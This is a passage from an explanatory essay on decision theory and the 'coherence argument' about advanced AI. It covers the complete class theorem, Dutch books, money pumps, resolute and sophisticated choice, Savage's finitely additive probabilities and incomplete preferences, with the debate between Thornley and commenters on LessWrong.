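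The utilities that the complete class theorem assumes usually come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies to agents that satisfy all four of its axioms for gambles with known odds. The complete class theorem therefore adds a prior to an agent that already maximises expected utility when the odds are known. It does not show that an arbitrary agent must maximise expected utility just to avoid dominated policies.

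Using one number per outcome also requires complete preferences within each state. If an agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, no two numbers can represent its preferences, because any two would imply that it is indifferent or prefers one of them. A policy that yields the egg in state 1 then has no definite position in the diagram, so the separating-line argument doesn't apply.

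Without mixing, the available policies are isolated points and need not form a convex region. A policy can then lie below the line joining two others, as policy C does, and be undominated even though no prior makes it optimal.

The theorem can also fail if there are infinitely many states. Suppose someone has written down a positive whole number. An agent can refuse to bet, which is worth 0, or name a number *n*. The agent wins 1 if the hidden number is at most *n* and loses 1 if it is larger. An ordinary prior gives almost all its probability to the numbers up to some point, so naming a large enough *n* has positive expected utility and refusing is never optimal. But no bet or mixture of bets dominates refusing, because each loses on average if the hidden number is large enough.

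### The hospital budget as a set of exchange rates

The separating line also appears in Arbital's example of Robert, a hospital administrator who spends $100 million so that no rearrangement would save more lives. Yudkowsky shows this by supposing that Robert cares more about a ten-year-old than about a seventy-year-old. Each way of spending the budget is then a point on a graph, with the number of children saved on one axis and the number of old people saved on the other.

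| In the theorem | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Utility in each state | Lives saved in each group |
| Probability of each state | Relative value of a life in each group |
| Mixing two policies | Dividing money between two programmes |

If Robert's spending is undominated, he can't save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. A line then separates the outcomes he can achieve from those that would be better, and he acts as if he traded old people's lives for children's at the rate given by its slope.

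Suppose he has no consistent rate. In one ward he moves $100,000 to save 2 children instead of 8 old people, which makes sense only if a child's life is worth at least 4 old people's. In another ward he gives up 1 child to save 2 old people, which makes sense only if a child's life is worth at most 2 old people's. If he reversed half of the first transfer and all of the second, he would save just as many children and 2 more old people.

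The price per life that Robert appears to pay arises in the same way, with dollars in place of one of the groups. Like the supporting prior in the triangle, it may not be unique. If he funded everything that cost less than $500,000 per life, rejected everything above $600,000, and had no options in between, any price between those two figures would fit his choices equally well.

Yudkowsky's exceptions for large options arise where the mixing assumption fails. In one of them, Robert has $4 million left and spends it on saving 8 lives, at $500,000 each, because a programme that would save 15 lives costs $5 million. He has passed up lives at about $333,000 each, yet he could not have spent the $4 million better. If he could have funded four-fifths of the larger programme, he would have saved 12 people, and his choices would again have been consistent with a single price per life.

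### The other theorems that writers cite

Writers on AI cite several more theorems in support of the coherence argument. Thornley looked up what each of them establishes.

| Theorem | Subject | Does it concern dominated policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries with known probabilities | No |
| Savage | Preferences between acts, which yield both probabilities and utilities | No |
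| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences between propositions, including propositions about one's own acts | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief | No |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief and the bets they support | Yes, but not preferences in general |
| Complete class | Policies, for an agent with utilities | Yes, but with complete preferences assumed |

The three theorems about preferences are representation theorems, which means that any agent that satisfies their axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. They don't show that an agent that breaks the axioms loses anything. Some of Savage's axioms resemble dominance conditions. One requires, roughly, that an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers to receive it on any event it considers possible. But the theorem assumes this condition and doesn't show that breaking it leads to a loss.

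Cox's theorem, which concerns only beliefs, shows that degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Cox assumed that the plausibility of a statement is a real number.

Dutch book arguments come closer to supporting the coherence argument, because they end in a guaranteed loss. In one of Arbital's examples, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. This person will trade an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will end up with 0.8 apples however the coin lands. Someone whose probabilities for all possible results add up to only 0.9 will refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples.

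Another of Arbital's examples concerns conditional probability. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any of these tickets:

- For $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.
- For $0.70, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry.
- For $0.20, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled, with no refund.

The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42. A customer sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the last. The customer makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead, so the bookmaker loses money in every state.

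These arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but, as Thornley points out, not its preferences, so an agent could have flawless probabilities and still violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The arguments also assume that the agent turns its beliefs into bets in a particular way. One objection, raised in *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, is that they seem to presuppose some form of expected-utility maximisation already. Yudkowsky concedes that no real bookmaker should buy and sell at the same price, and he treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that only requires the agent to prefer more apples to fewer.

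In a 2007 appendix, Omohundro tried to prove directly that an agent without vulnerabilities maximises expected utility. Thornley finds two errors in the proof. Omohundro ignored Completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they were a full ranking, and he ignored Continuity. For gambles with known odds, Omohundro said he was simplifying a 1987 argument by Green, but Green had assumed every axiom except Independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence.

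### Thornley's conclusion and the replies to it

Thornley concludes that no theorem proves the first step of the coherence argument. He accepts that money-pump arguments are meant to support the same conclusion, but denies that they are theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. Proving a theorem that assumes an axiom does not show that capable agents satisfy the axiom.

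Much of the disagreement in the comments on Thornley's post was about what counts as a "coherence theorem". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the post's title plainly wrong. He uses the term loosely for any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property. He said Thornley's reasoning would also let someone claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, merely because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can be disputed. Thornley answered that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does count under this looser definition, but that the first step is still false and the coherence argument still fails.

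Habryka found Completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it and did not seem very dumb. Thornley replied that he was working on one. Habryka added that few of the writers Thornley had quoted believed that every advanced AI must be exactly representable as an expected-utility maximiser. He said one could easily imagine a very powerful system that broke the axioms only over something trivial that never came up. Thornley said this did not address his claim, because he denied the first step even on its weak reading, which requires only one losing situation per agent.

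Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. He would exploit circular preferences with a money pump like the pizza diner's. If an agent could not compare two goods, it would have no reason to object to a swap, so he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle. He said that these two arguments and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that an agent can avoid such cycles if it takes account of what it has already turned down.

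Even if both of Yudkowsky's arguments succeed, combining them leaves another gap. Complete and transitive preferences give the agent only a ranking of outcomes, but the complete class theorem needs utilities that the agent averages when it mixes policies. Getting those utilities from preferences also takes von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, Independence and Continuity, which need their own justification. Money-pump arguments for these axioms exist, but using them would make the result depend on several such arguments and their assumptions, and the complete class theorem would supply only the prior.

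### An attempt at a precise version

In *Let's look for coherence theorems*, Valdes (2023) tried to state the disputed claim precisely enough to be proved or refuted. In the paper's model, a single player takes an unlimited number of turns and receives some information about a hidden state on each turn. The player ranks the outcomes, perhaps incompletely. A strategy counts as utility maximisation if it is the best one for some prior and some utility function that respects this ranking. Valdes conjectured that every strategy that does not meet this condition is weakly dominated.

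The conjecture is false. In Valdes's counterexample, the hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, or can play and pick a number, losing if it matches the hidden one and winning otherwise. Nothing dominates refusing, because any number the player picks might be the hidden one. But let *a* be the utility lost by losing and *b* the utility gained by winning, compared with refusing. If the player's pick matches with probability *p*, playing is worth

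*b* − *p*(*a* + *b*)

compared with refusing. Under any prior, some numbers have probabilities as small as one likes, so the player can always find a pick that makes this positive. Refusing is then never the best strategy, however bad losing is.

The result holds only among strategies that don't randomise. A player who picks at random from *N* numbers loses with probability at most 1/*N* in any state, so for a large enough *N* this mixed strategy strictly dominates refusing. The betting game described earlier, in which the agent wins if the hidden number is no larger than the one it names, fails even with randomisation.

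Valdes says that the complete class theorem settles the conjecture for games in which only one turn matters, and leaves it open for games with a fixed maximum number of turns. But if a game with a fixed maximum number of turns has finitely many states, actions and possible observations, it has finitely many policies, so one can write it as a table. The theorem then applies to a player who has utilities and can randomise. It does not settle the conjecture for players who can only rank outcomes.

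One reader of the post thought that the counterexample used the wrong standard, because a strategy that refuses every good bet because it might lose seems to be doing something wrong even if nothing dominates it. Another guessed that undominated strategies will cluster around utility maximisation as an environment becomes more complex, but gave no proof. Valdes replied that even a precise version of this conjecture would be much weaker than the original claim.

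### Maximisers that tie an act with a better one

According to the coherence argument, an agent that avoids dominated policies must maximise expected utility. The argument's defenders also recommend maximising expected utility as a protection against dominated policies. This protection works with finitely many states if the prior gives every state a positive probability. It can fail with infinitely many states, as it does in the theory that Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

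Savage's acts assign an outcome to each state, as policies do here. He counted every set of states as an event with a probability, and his axioms imply that an agent can divide any event into parts of any smaller probability. A single state cannot be divided, so each state has probability zero. There must also be infinitely many states, but *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) showed that the set of states can be the whole numbers.

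But if the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with probability 0, their probabilities add up to 0, while the probability that one of them is true is 1. So the probabilities are finitely additive, meaning they add up correctly for any finite number of separate events, but not countably additive, which would require the same for an infinite sequence of separate events.

Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, illustrates the consequences with a "uniform" distribution over the whole numbers. Even numbers have probability 1/2, multiples of 7 have probability 1/7, and any finite set of numbers has probability zero. An act that yields utility 1/*n* in state *n* strictly dominates one that always yields 0, because it is better in every state. But it yields more than 0.01 only in states 1 to 99, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is at most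 0.01. The same reasoning works for any other positive number, so its expected utility is 0, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

Earlier writers had found examples of this kind. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* reports a proof by Shuo Li and Jingni Yang that every agent satisfying Savage's axioms has the problem, whatever its probabilities. When there are uncountably many states, they also assume the axiom of constructibility, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

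The proof starts with an event A that has positive probability but is made up of an infinite sequence of separate parts, each with probability zero. One act yields the same outcome throughout A. A second act is identical outside A but yields a better outcome on each part, raising utility by at most 1 on the first part, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The first 99 parts together have probability zero, and beyond them the improvement is at most 1/100. Again, the bound can be made as small as one likes, so the two acts have the same expected utility. The construction needs outcomes that vary continuously, such as amounts of money. It also needs acts with infinitely many different outcomes, since any finite set of improvements has a smallest one.

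Li says this is not a money pump, because the agent is only indifferent and whether anyone could exploit that depends on further assumptions. But in a comment on Thornley's post, Li adds that a simple Dutch book also works against Savage's agents. Stinchcombe describes one from 1962, due to Ernest Adams, in which the agent strictly prefers every step. The agent gives state *n* a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the probabilities of the single states add up to only 1/2. For each *n* it can accept a gamble that pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for certain and costs 0.8 if *n* is the true state. Each gamble has a positive expected value, and so does any finite collection of them. But an agent that accepts all of them receives 1/2 in total and pays 0.8 in whichever state is true, so it loses 0.3 for certain.

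Countable additivity removes the problem. Suppose one act is better than another throughout an event with positive probability and is never worse. Let E₁ be the set of states where it is better by more than 1, E₂ the set where it is better by more than 1/2, E₃ by more than 1/3, and so on. Together these sets cover the event. If they all had probability zero, the event would too, by countable additivity. So at least one set, Eₖ, has positive probability, and the better act's expected utility is higher by at least P(Eₖ)/k.

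But the agent can then no longer assign a probability to every set of states. Wakker showed that the probabilities in Savage's model cannot be countably additive unless one excludes some sets of states and the acts that depend on them. Stinchcombe argues that this restricts the agent little at any single state, because the agent can still change what an act yields there in any way. Replying to a reader, Li agrees that the result does not apply to countably additive theories, which are widely used, but says that an agent with general intelligence should be able to evaluate every act. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper on the same construction, gives other ways to block the result: adding dominance as a separate axiom, or restricting the acts, the outcomes or the states.

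Li does not claim that any physical AI system needs infinitely many states, and a machine that distinguishes only finitely many is safe from this failure. In infinite problems, though, the choice between countably and finitely additive priors affects both directions of the complete class theorem. In the betting game, no countably additive prior supports refusing to bet, but the uniform distribution over the whole numbers, which is only finitely additive, does. It gives every finite set probability zero, so an agent with this prior expects to lose any bet it makes. More generally, if utilities are bounded, the separating argument still gives a prior for every undominated policy, but that prior may be only finitely additive, and maximising expected utility with such a prior no longer guarantees that a policy is undominated. A policy that is optimal for a countably additive prior is never strictly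 dominated, but some undominated policies are not optimal for any such prior.

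## How plans made in advance come apart from choices made later

The theorems treat an agent as if it picked a whole policy at once. But an agent that acts over time chooses each step as it comes, and by a later step it may no longer want to do what it planned. Whether it ends up following a dominated policy depends on both its preferences and how it deals with its future choices.

A naive agent looks at all the plans still open to it, picks the one it likes best and takes the first step, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. It does the same at the next choice point. A sophisticated agent works out what it would do at the last choice points, treats those choices as settled, and reasons back to the present, a method known as backward induction. A resolute agent adopts the plan it likes best at the outset and sticks to it, even where it would otherwise have chosen something else.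 Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds myopic choice, which treats each decision as if it were the only one the agent would ever make, as the pizza diner did in accepting all three swaps.

### Three agents with the same preferences

Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This is an Allais pattern and violates Independence, because an 11% chance of receiving each option in the first pair produces the second pair (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10).

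An organiser will draw one ball from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. The agent has a free "safe" ticket, which pays $1 million if the number is 11 or lower. Before the draw, it can pay $1 to swap this for a "risky" ticket, which pays $5 million if the number is 10 or lower. For another $1 it can lock the risky ticket, which rules out any later swap. After the draw, the organiser announces only whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, an agent with an unlocked risky ticket can pay $1 to swap back to the safe one. These fees are too small to change any of the agent's preferences between the prizes.

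| Policy | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safe ticket | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Swap, and keep the risky ticket | $4,999,999 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Swap, then swap back if the number is 11 or lower | $999,998 | $999,998 | −$1 |
| Swap and lock | $4,999,998 | −$2 | −$2 |

Before the draw, the naive agent likes the second policy best because it offers a 10% chance of $5 million for a dollar, so it pays to swap tickets. If the organiser then announces that the number is 11 or lower, the agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million and pays another dollar to swap back. It has then followed the third policy, which is strictly dominated by keeping the safe ticket.

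The sophisticated agent foresees that if it swaps without locking, it will swap back, so it does not consider the second policy achievable. That leaves the safe ticket and the locked risky ticket, and it prefers the locked one, so it pays $2. Its policy is also strictly dominated, because swapping and keeping the risky ticket without locking would leave it a dollar richer whichever ball comes out.

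The resolute agent pays $1 for the risky ticket and keeps it after the announcement. No other policy returns as much on balls 1 to 10, so no other policy dominates this one, and the agent has wasted no money.

The lock comes from Gustafsson's money pump for Independence, which he traces to the economist Peter Hammond. In Gustafsson's version, the agent starts with the risky ticket and pays only to rule out swapping it later for the safe one.

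All three agents rank the prizes and their chances in the same way, so their preferences alone do not explain why two of them follow dominated policies. The preferences still matter, because an agent that maximises expected utility would do equally well under all three rules. The announcement divides each ticket's chance of winning by 0.11, so the same ticket still has the higher expected utility. If we ignore the small fees, such an agent never wants to depart from its plan.

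Jaffray describes the difference using two properties. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at every later choice, it still considers its original plan the best way to continue. It is separable if its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. Expected-utility maximisers have both properties. The sophisticated agent with Allais preferences is separable but not dynamically consistent, while the resolute agent gives up separability to keep to its plan.

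Allais's original example requires a slightly different money pump, because it doesn't include a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent owns a package that gives it the less attractive option from one pair if a coin lands heads, and the less attractive option from the other pair if it lands tails. After the toss, the agent can pay two small fees to trade up.

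| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original package | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million |
| After trading up | 10% chance of $5 million | $1 million for sure |

Before the coin toss, both packages offer a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A sophisticated agent knows that it will trade up whichever way the coin lands, and so will pay two fees for the chances it already has. If someone offers to cancel the later trades for a single fee, it accepts. It could have kept the original package for free by refusing every offer.

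### The case against resolute choice

If resolute choice is acceptable, an agent can violate Independence without ever following a strictly dominated policy. In any problem with finitely many policies, it only has to rank each policy below those that strictly dominate it and then carry out the one it ranks first. Allais preferences allow such a ranking. Defenders of money-pump arguments for Independence therefore need a reason to rule out resolute choice.

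Gustafsson relies on separability, which he takes to be a requirement of rationality. Hammond's 1988 case for expected utility rested on a similar but stronger requirement. Once the organiser has announced a number of 11 or lower, the agent is choosing between a million dollars and a gamble, and the other 89 balls are irrelevant. If it prefers the million after considering everything it cares about, keeping the risky ticket goes against that preference. Before the draw, the agent had a good reason for its plan, which gave it a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson argues that this reason no longer applies when the agent decides whether to swap back.

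A defender could answer that adopting the plan makes the agent unable to deviate. Hammond objects that removing one's own later options is itself an option, so it belongs in the decision tree. Gustafsson gives the example of Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. An agent that can bind itself at no cost has a free lock, but the ticket problem stipulates that the lock costs a dollar.

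The agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, and so come to prefer the risky ticket. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid a loss, the money-pump argument against those preferences has succeeded. He also treats changing preferences as another option, one that the designer of a money pump could make costly.

Alternatively, the agent may care about keeping to its plans. Its choice after the announcement is then between "a million after abandoning my plan" and "a gamble after keeping to it", and it can prefer the gamble without inconsistency. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it, just as having spent money on a project is no reason to finish it.

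### Machina's and McClennen's defence

The economist Mark Machina rejected separability in 1989. He argued that an agent that cares about risk need not treat the risks it has already run as if they had never existed. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. If she ignored the toss, she would want to toss again.

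Gustafsson accepts the mother's choice but explains it differently. For her, Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one, so she does not need to look back at the rest of the decision tree. He allows outcomes to differ in this way only when it can be rational not to be indifferent between them, which he thinks is true of fairness but not of keeping to a plan. His case against resolute choice therefore depends on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about, and the formal theory of preferences cannot settle that.

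The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, regarded it as a form of cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. The self before the draw and the self after the announcement both do badly if they work against each other, since the earlier one pays for a lock to restrain the later one. Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate, since game theorists recommend the sophisticated solution to players who cannot rely on each other. But he points out that successive selves share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

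According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and Gauthier held that it is rational to deliberate in the way that best serves one's concerns and to act on the result, even when that action does not serve them best. Their hardest case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives before the afternoon, so drinking the toxin then gains nothing, and a person who expects to refuse cannot sincerely form the intention. A resolute person can form it and collect the million, but then has to drink, which McClennen and Gauthier consider rational. Many philosophers find this implausible, including some who think people should stick to their plans in ordinary cases of temptation.

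Gustafsson's objections concern whether resolute choice is rational, not whether capable agents will use it. A program could compute a plan before the draw and carry it out without consulting its preferences again. It would not lose the dollar, even if Gustafsson is right that a rational agent would reconsider. So the second step of the coherence argument, that advanced systems will not follow dominated policies, could be true even of a program that violates Independence.

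### Circular preferences and foresight

Similar difficulties arise for money pumps that target circular preferences. Gustafsson describes a university dean who has three contracts to offer a new recruit in 1955: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference in salary is large.

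In the simplest money pump, a recruit starts with the full professorship. The dean offers to replace it with the assistant post, then to replace that with the associate post, and finally to restore the full professorship for $20. A myopic recruit accepts each offer and ends up with the post she started with and $20 less.

A recruit with the same circular preferences can avoid this money pump by backward induction if she knows about all three offers in advance. She knows that if she reaches the last offer with the associate post, she will pay $20 for the full professorship. So at the second offer she is choosing between the assistant post and a full professorship that costs her $20, and she prefers the assistant post. She therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

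The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found one that does, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), by making the dean persistent. The dean still makes three offers in total, but if the recruit refuses an offer, he repeats it. She will accept the last offer whatever she holds by then, because each offer is for something she prefers. Working backwards:

- If she has the assistant post at the second offer, accepting leads to the full professorship less $20, and refusing leads to the associate post. She accepts.
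- If she still has the full professorship at the second offer, accepting leads to the associate post, and refusing leads to the assistant post. She accepts.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to the full professorship less $20, and refusing leads to the associate post. She accepts.

She ends up paying $20 for the contract she already had. Gustafsson points out that this argument assumes the recruit would expect to choose rationally even after irrationally refusing an offer, and it is not clear why she should.

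*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes this weakness by putting the payment first. The dean asks for $20 to let the recruit keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant post in place of the full professorship. She would accept that last offer, so she would take the associate post to avoid ending up with the assistant post. Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and she pays. Under backward induction she would accept whichever offer she faced, and accepting ends the meeting, so the argument needs no assumption about how she would reason after a mistake.

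This is a forcing money pump, because the recruit's preferences require each losing choice. Gustafsson shows how to lengthen it until she pays more than $1 million, provided that her preferences stay circular when all the contracts improve by the same small amount. He also extends the argument to failures of transitivity that involve indifference. If the recruit were indifferent between two options in the circle, making one of them slightly worse could lead her to prefer the other without changing her other preferences in the circle. This extension assumes completeness, which requires a separate money-pump argument.

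A resolute recruit can still decide to keep the full professorship and refuse every offer. *Money Pump with Foresight* grants that nobody can exploit her, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality concerns each action separately rather than the whole series. Rabinowicz also doubts that being openly exploitable must be a sign of irrationality.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed another way to avoid exploitation, which he called self-regulation. Where possible, the agent refuses any option that could lead, through choices it is permitted to make, to a result it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the available plans. The recruit would never choose to pay $20 for a full professorship she could have for nothing, so she refuses to pay at the start. Gustafsson answers that her refusal is still irrational by the backward-induction argument. Ahmed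 replies that she avoids exploitation all the same. Gustafsson sets this reply aside because his subject is rationality, but it matters for predicting how capable agents will behave, since pressure to avoid losses might lead them to self-regulate while keeping their circular preferences.

### Why continuity has only a near-pump

No one has found a money pump for continuity. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the chance of a second bar.

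In an example from Bales, such a person is due to receive two candy bars with a small risk of death attached. She prefers one bar for certain to this gamble. If she also prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, she must prefer two bars less a penny to the gamble, so she will pay a penny to remove the risk. She will pay the same penny whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or smaller still, even though the benefit of removing it shrinks towards zero.

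However small the risk, though, she is not certain to lose by paying. In the state where she would have died, paying the penny saves her life, so keeping the gamble does not strictly dominate paying. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitability".

Some agents that violate continuity cannot be money-pumped into a sure loss. Gustafsson gives the example of an agent that minimises the probability of the worst possible outcome, then breaks ties by minimising the probability of the next worst, and so on. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and Independence, but it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility over all lotteries, because no finite utility is low enough for the worst outcome. This agent is a counterexample to the claim that every agent that cannot be represented this way is liable to follow dominated policies.

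The exception may matter little in practice. If the agent only ever faces a finite set of lotteries, we can choose utilities far enough apart that expected utility ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The candy lover then behaves like someone who assigns death an enormous but finite disutility.

Gustafsson thinks it is still irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in one's chances, though he finds the argument for this less compelling than the case against a sure loss. He allows that an infinite difference in value between outcomes might justify the payment, but warns that a person who valued something infinitely would presumably pay any finite sum for the slightest extra chance of getting it. Bales doubts that an advanced AI system would necessarily avoid such payments.

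### Selecting undominated policies without expected utility

A resolute agent avoids strictly dominated policies if it can find the plan it ranks first. Jaffray warns that comparing every plan may be intractable even in medium-sized problems. Expected-utility maximisers don't have to compare every plan, because they can work backwards through the decision tree and solve each part separately. For other agents, working backwards can lead to a dominated policy, as it does for the sophisticated agent that pays for the lock.

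Jaffray shows that the same thing can happen with unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent is averse to ambiguity, meaning that it dislikes betting on chances it does not know, so it would rather win $100 on red than on black. It will see the result of a fair coin toss before choosing its bet:

- After heads, it can bet on red, or bet on black and receive a $2 bonus.
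- After tails, it can bet on red, or bet on yellow and receive a $2 bonus.
- Before the toss, it can instead sign a contract that bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails, with a $1 bonus.

Before the toss, a plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, because it wins half the time that the ball is black and half the time that it is yellow. After the toss, the plan requires a bet on one colour whose chance is unknown. The agent foresees that it would then choose red instead, so it gives up on the $2 bonus and signs the contract for the $1 bonus. Making the same two bets without the contract would have paid a dollar more in every state.

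To avoid such results, Jaffray starts with several sets of positive weights on the states, which act as different priors. For each set, the agent works backwards to find the policy with the highest expected gain. Because the weights are all positive, nothing dominates these policies. The agent then works backwards through the tree again, applying its own criterion, such as aversion to ambiguity, at each choice point, but considering only continuations that belong to one of these policies. It may combine parts of different policies from different branches only if the combination also belongs to one of these policies, so the result is always undominated.

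The method needs one backward calculation for each set of weights, which takes much less computation than comparing all the policies. But it examines only a sample of the undominated policies and may miss the one the agent would have liked best. It also relies on later selves accepting choices they dislike. Jaffray describes a version in which each self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed amount of the best one that self could secure. This version can fail to find any policy that all the selves accept.

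Every policy on Jaffray's list maximises expected gain under some prior, so an observer who sees only one problem could mistake the agent for an expected-utility maximiser. But the agent chooses the policy by its own criterion, and its choice in the next problem may correspond to a different prior.

### Rebuilding beliefs as data arrive

An agent may also depart from its plan because it has changed how it represents its uncertainty. In *The Price of Relearning*, Yanç (2026) studies decision makers who work with a range of credible probabilities and judge each action by its worst expected value over that range. When new data arrive, a retailer forecasting demand, for example, can either update every probability in the old range by Bayes' rule or update its central estimate and build a new range around it.

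Suppose the retailer starts with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the probability of high demand. It then sees a signal that has an 80% chance of appearing if demand is high and a 20% chance if demand is low. A risky product gains 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low, while a safe product gains 0.3 either way. If *p* is the lowest probability of high demand in the range, the risky product has a worst-case expected value of 2*p* − 1.

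| After the signal | Range for high demand | Worst-case value of risky product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the old range | 0.632 to 0.903 | 0.263 | Safe |
| Build a new range | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 | Risky |

The retailer planned to sell the safe product after this signal, but now chooses the risky one. Neither choice dominates the other, since the risky product does better if demand is high. But a sophisticated retailer that judged by the updated old range would pay up to about 0.037 after the signal to commit itself to the safe product. Selling the safe product without paying would strictly dominate paying, as in the case of paying to lock the ticket.

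The two methods disagree here because the rebuilt range is narrower than the updated one. Bayes' rule shifts every probability's log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by the same amount, so the updated range keeps its original width of about 1.69 on that scale, while the rebuilt range has a width of about 1.35. Yanç proves that if the retailer might receive evidence of any strength in either direction, the rebuilt range always matches the updated one only if its width on this scale never changes. A range that narrows towards the truth as data accumulate must therefore conflict with earlier plans at some point, unless it was a single probability from the start.

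Yanç calls the resulting loss of welfare the Price of Relearning and proposes restricting decision makers to methods of rebuilding that preserve their earlier evaluations. For a finite model that lists every possibility, the effects of a given method can be calculated in time that grows polynomially with the model's size. But certifying a worst-case reward across all the cases a method allows is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem.

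## Incomplete preferences and dominated policies

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, Independence and continuity all assume completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options. Thornley points out that Gustafsson acknowledges this in a footnote. The arguments therefore don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, which also can't be represented as maximising expected utility. So the coherence argument needs a separate reason to think that capable agents will have complete preferences.

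### Gaps and indifference

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It can be indifferent, which means it likes each option at least as much as the other, or it can have a preferential gap, which means it likes neither at least as much as the other.

Thornley's test with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option, or taking a dollar away, always turns indifference into a preference but can leave a preferential gap unchanged.

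An agent that always has to choose something can still have a gap in its preferences. A person who picks the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday could be indifferent or could have a gap. To tell which, an observer also has to offer her the album against the egg plus a dollar. If she still sometimes takes the album, although she always takes the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, no utilities fit her choices, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

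Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, hold that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and that decision theory should be revised to advise people who have them. Forcing these people to choose can mislead anyone who learns from their choices. Developers of language models usually ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational in the data the machine learns from, because she may choose at random and reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again.

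### A money pump that permits a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose a collector owns the egg (A). She can keep it, or give it up and then choose between the album (B) and the egg minus a dollar (A−). She prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. She knows all this in advance.

| Policy | Result |
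|---|---|
| Keep the egg | A |
| Give up the egg, then take the album | B |
| Give up the egg, then take the egg less a dollar | A− |

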